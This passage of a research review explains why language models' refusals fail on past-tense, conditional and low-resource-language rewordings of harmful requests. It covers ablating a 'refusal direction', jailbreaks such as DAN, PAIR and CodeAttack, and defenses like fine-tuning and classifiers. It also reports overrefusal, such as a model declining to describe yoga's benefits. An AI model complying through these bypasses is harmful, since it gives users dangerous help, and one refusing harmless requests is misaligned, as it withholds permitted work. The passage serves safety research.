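Refusal holds up well in Spanish and German, poorly in Korean on two of the models, and hardly at all in Yoruba. The results in Spanish and German may not be due to generalization, because the developers may have trained the models on refusals in those languages. Meta's annotators had already written some prompts in languages other than English for Llama 2.

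The contrast between languages and tenses is therefore weaker than Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested. A model can fail as badly on a translation as on a change of tense, most often in languages with little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance in these tests means only that the model didn't refuse. A model that barely understands Tajik may give a useless answer, so the share of requests that got a harmful answer is probably lower than these figures.

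### A direction for refusal

Despite these differences between languages, a model doesn't seem to learn refusal entirely separately in each one. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, suggests that much of the mechanism is shared.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

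r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gives a candidate vector for each layer and for each of several token positions at the end of the prompt. The researchers kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − (x · u) u

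where u is r scaled to length 1. For an invented example with only two dimensions, suppose that the averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Then r is (3, 4) and u is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along u, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction at every layer and position largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also found that adversarial suffixes keep this direction from spreading through the model's activations, which would explain why a suffix found for one request often works on others.

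Wang and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction computed from English prompts sharply increased compliance in the other languages they tested, and that directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. Refusals in different languages seem to use the same mechanism, but a harmful request activates it much less reliably in some languages than in others.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak separation between the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts in languages other than English. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of separation was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), yet the model complied with 83% of the Yoruba requests and under 4% of the German ones. Ivanova's results on Qwen2.5-14B fit the explanation better, with separation clearest in English, weaker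 in Belarusian, and close to zero in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir.

Ivanova also found limits to the shared mechanism. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. This is unsurprising because the method finds a refusal direction by comparing prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers, and the model refused almost none of the prompts in these two languages.

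Refusal also involves more than one direction within English. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, although the directions for safety-related refusals were fairly similar. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect on behavior, but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

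### Recognizing harm without refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the direction that separates the two groups in Arditi and colleagues' method might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harm from refusal by also including harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

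Zhao and colleagues compared a model's hidden states at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions the model accepted resembled those for other harmful instructions. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they resembled those for harmless instructions it accepted. The model thus seems to detect harm first and determine its response slightly later. The researchers also computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and found that its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

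To check that the two directions do different things, they asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, such as baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore made the model use a word of refusal even when that word meant the request was safe.

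A reader of the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to help. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mostly produce words of refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline. This weakens the claim that the direction represents refusal as a concept, but it fits the prefilling evidence that refusal depends heavily on how the answer begins.

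Some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, as Kwon found with prefilling. *HARC* (2026) compared how three attacks affected a model as it read the prompt. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed only the refusal signal. PAIR's rewritten prompts made the request look harmless to the model. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as programming code, suppressed both the refusal and harmfulness signals. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly after the model had begun its answer, too late to change how it responded.

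When a harmful request changes grammatical form, the evidence suggests that models still recognize the harm. Klerings and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful commands from harmless ones, then tested it on questions, conditional sentences and other forms. Its accuracy was about 70% for every form, including commands, although the models' compliance rates varied widely between forms. But 70% is a weak result when guessing would score 50%. The models refuse harmful commands far more reliably than the probe detects them, so the probe must be missing much of the information the models use.

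Xu and colleagues examined 13 cases in which a model refused a harmful statement but not the same claim written as a question followed by "yes". The activations for the two versions differed at the layer studied. When the researchers used this difference to change the activations, refusal returned in 12 of the 13 cases. This is not very surprising, since the change makes the activations more like those for the original statement, but it does show that the "yes" had not fully undone the effect of the question form inside the model.

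### Explaining the past tense

There are at least four explanations for why the past tense works, and some of them are compatible with one another.

The simplest explanation is that developers trained the models on too few refusals of questions about the past. Public training sets do contain far more commands than questions. Klerings and colleagues found that commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts in the data for three families of open models, depending on the family and the stage of training. Those figures cover all prompts, not just harmful ones.

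Their training experiment on Llama-3.1-8B also included a model trained without refusal examples. Comparing it with the model whose refusal examples were all commands shows how far those refusals generalize. The last column gives the share of the original success rate that the training removed.

| Form of the harmful request | No refusal examples | Refusals of commands only | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
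| Command | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Declarative sentence | 27% | 5% | 81% |
| Question about the future | 76% | 40% | 47% |
| Question about the present | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Question about the past | 86% | 58% | 33% |
| Conditional sentence | 90% | 85% | 6% |

Refusal training on commands carried over well to declarative sentences, partly to questions, and hardly at all to conditional sentences. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is the clearest evidence that a model can fail to refuse a request when its refusal training lacked examples phrased that way.

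However, most of the gap in the table between questions about the past and questions about the present existed even without refusal training. After training on refused commands, the success rate was 20 points higher for questions about the past, but without any refusal examples it was already 17 points higher. The gap may come from pretraining or from the ordinary instructions, or questions about the past may simply be easier for the model to answer. The comparison uses one small model and one training run of each kind, so differences of a few points mean little.

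As a second explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that a model represents the same concept similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently, so a refusal learned in one tense doesn't carry over to the other. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) found some support for this. They searched four open models for attention heads (the units through which a layer draws on earlier tokens) that were important when the past tense worked as a jailbreak but not when it failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier using the activations of one such head could tell past from present tense with about 77% accuracy.

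Switching off these heads reduced the success rate of past-tense rewordings from 42% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 38% to 34% on Gemma-2-9B. Switching off random heads reduced it by only one or two points. Information about tense therefore affects refusal, but most of the weakness remained. The hypothesis is also too general, because a model has to distinguish languages too, or it couldn't reply in the right one. A difference affects refusal only if it reaches the part of the model that triggers refusal, and the Korean and Yoruba results show that a difference of language can reach it.

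A third possibility is that models judge past events to be less harmful. The o1 models' reasoning summaries support this, because they often gave the historical setting as a reason to answer. Klerings and colleagues' probe suggests the opposite for smaller models without such reasoning, because it detected harm about equally well in every form of the request. The explanation could hold for some models and not others.

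The fourth explanation is that the model detects the harm, but this fails to trigger refusal. Missing training data could explain how the model came to be that way, so the two explanations are compatible. Harmful requests in training were mostly commands, so the model could reduce its loss by refusing when harm and a command appeared together, without learning that harm alone was enough. The results of Klerings and colleagues' steering experiment are what we would expect if the model had learned to refuse only this combination. The explanation fits changes of grammar best, and fits attacks like CodeAttack poorly because they weaken the harm signal itself.

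### Training on the past tense

If models miss past-tense requests because their refusal training lacks examples of them, adding such examples should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They randomly chose 50 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, collected 394 past-tense versions of them, and paired each version with the same short refusal. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model on these refusals mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests, with 20 attempts each.

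Every run used the same number of refusals, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 19,300 in the mixture with 2% refusals to about 900 in the one with 30%. The researchers measured overrefusal on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests and used GPT-4 to judge the attacks.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Direct requests | Past tense | Overrefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
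| Original model | 0% | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

Even the mixture with the fewest refusals cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds, and it raised the overrefusal rate by only three percentage points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare it with Llama-3 8B, which had a slightly higher attack success rate (27%) and a much higher overrefusal rate (19%). With 5% refusals in the mixture, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. With 30%, the model resisted the attack no better and refused most of the harmless requests.

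The original model's rates match those from the main experiment on all 100 requests, while the fine-tuned models' rates come from the 50 held-out requests. The drop from 74% is therefore measured across slightly different sets of requests, but it is far too large for that difference to explain. With 50 test requests, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse harmful requests in the past tense, and that training on 50 requests carried over to 50 others. The weakness was therefore not built into the model or the training method. The experiment does not show that missing examples caused the weakness, since enough counterexamples would also correct a model that had learned to treat questions about the past as harmless.

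We also can't tell whether the model learned that a harmful request remains harmful in the past tense or became more likely to refuse any question about what people used to do. The overrefusal test can't distinguish these possibilities, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests are commands. A fairer test would include harmless questions about the past, such as how people pruned apple trees, and borderline ones, such as how the police uncovered a famous fraud.

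Park and colleagues repeated the training on four open models and found a less favorable trade-off. They used a set of difficult harmless prompts, which the models often refused even before the training.

| Model | Past tense: before, 5%, 30% refusals | Overrefusal: before, 5%, 30% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 21%, 3% | 29%, 51%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51%, 47%, 0% | 13%, 39%, 99% |
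| Gemma-2-9B | 38%, 0%, 0% | 71%, 89%, 95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28%, 21%, 8% | 44%, 58%, 92% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture with 5% refusals tripled overrefusal and barely affected the attack. On Gemma-2-9B, the same mixture stopped the attack but reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 72% to 43%. The mixture that worked well for GPT-3.5 Turbo evidently does not work well for every model.

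An experiment with very small models suggests that refusal can spread from one task to another when a model uses the same internal pathway for both. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then trained each model to refuse one of these tasks and keep doing the other. Models trained equally on both tasks from the start used the same pathway for both, and early in refusal training they also refused the task they were supposed to keep doing. Models trained mostly on one task first used largely separate pathways and had little overrefusal.

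Bruijns and colleagues found that refusal training built on whichever components already performed the task. If a language model uses mostly the same components to answer harmful and harmless questions about history, we would expect training it to refuse the harmful ones to also affect how it responds to the harmless ones. However, their task was copying symbols, which is very different from answering questions, and they didn't test this in a large model.

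### Whether the repair reaches other rewordings

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test their fine-tuned models on future-tense questions, conditional sentences, other languages or related questions, so their results don't show whether each new form needs its own training examples. If it does, an attacker only has to find one form that the developer missed.

Park and colleagues provide a partial test. Their method learns to rescale the output of the heads linked to tense, trains the model on refusals with this rescaling in place, and then removes it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the success rate of past-tense rewording from 42% to 8%, of GCG from 15% to 1%, and of LogiBreak, which restates requests in formal logic, from 30% to 15%. But overrefusal rose from 29% to 67%, so the model may have resisted GCG and LogiBreak partly because it had become more likely to refuse requests in general.

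The mixed refusal examples in Klerings and colleagues' experiment covered the same kinds of grammar as the test, so their benefit shows that variety helps, but not that it protects against forms left out of training. Klerings and colleagues regard the experiment mainly as evidence about the cause. They expect any dataset to contain some bias, which a model may learn to rely on. They also tried circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal representations of harmful content, and the training for deeper refusal, but neither of these existing defenses removed the sensitivity to grammar.

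### Reasoning about a written policy

Another approach is to teach the model why it should refuse. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model on the text of safety policies, so that it can recall the relevant rule and apply it to a request before answering. A rule about content applies whether the request is phrased as a command, a question or a conditional sentence. The model still has to recognize that the request falls under the rule, but it can do so using its general understanding of language, which it learned in pretraining from text that includes all these forms.

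For this to work, the model has to identify the possible harm, recall a rule that covers the case, apply it correctly and write an answer consistent with its conclusion. The o1 models often identified the harm in past-tense requests, so they seem to have failed mostly at applying the rule. If a policy permits discussion of history, the model still has to judge how much detail is too much. A confident-sounding argument for answering can then be as harmful as a missing refusal example.

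Reasoning did make the o1 models' answers less informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the break between the reasoning and the answer works like a built-in output filter, because the model can reconsider before it writes anything for the user.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still found some sensitivity to tense in reasoning models. The LJ-Bench scores for o1 and o3-mini suggest a small remaining weakness, and the late-2025 figures for GPT-5.1 suggest a large one, but the two sets of tests used very different prompts and standards.

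None of these results isolates the effect of the policy text, because a reasoning model also differs from its predecessor in size, data and training. To measure what the policy adds, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with the policy and one without, and test both on rewordings that appeared in neither training set. Klerings and colleagues propose instilling values earlier in training, when a model still sees a wide variety of text. This might keep refusal from becoming tied to the few forms that are common in fine-tuning data.

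### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add separate classifiers. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model sees it. An output classifier reads the answer and can stop it before the user does. A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer lets it through:

p(harmful answer delivered) = p(request passes) × p(model complies | request passes) × p(answer passes | model complies)

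Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input classifier lets through 40% of reworded harmful requests, the model complies with 60% of those, and the output classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers. Users would then receive harmful answers to 1.2% of the requests. Anyone who tested only the finished product would find it very safe, although the model complies with most of the harmful requests that reach it.

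A model and its filters can be weak against the same requests, as the o1 models and their filters were, and the model's average compliance rate then understates the risk. An output classifier is less exposed to this problem, because a set of instructions looks much the same whether the question was in the past or present tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that detecting a harmful answer should be easier than anticipating every request that could lead to one.

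Attackers have sometimes found ways around classifiers. Classifiers can also block harmless requests, which adds to overrefusal. But a developer can retrain or replace them without changing the model and risking its other abilities, which is a major practical advantage. They protect only the service they are part of, so they don't help when someone runs an open model without them.

Zhao and colleagues tested a classifier, Latent Guard, that reads the model's internal harmfulness signal and flags a request even if the model is about to comply. On persuasive jailbreak prompts for Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard also kept working after the researchers fine-tuned the model to accept harmful instructions, because the fine-tuning changed the model's behavior but hardly affected its harmfulness signal.
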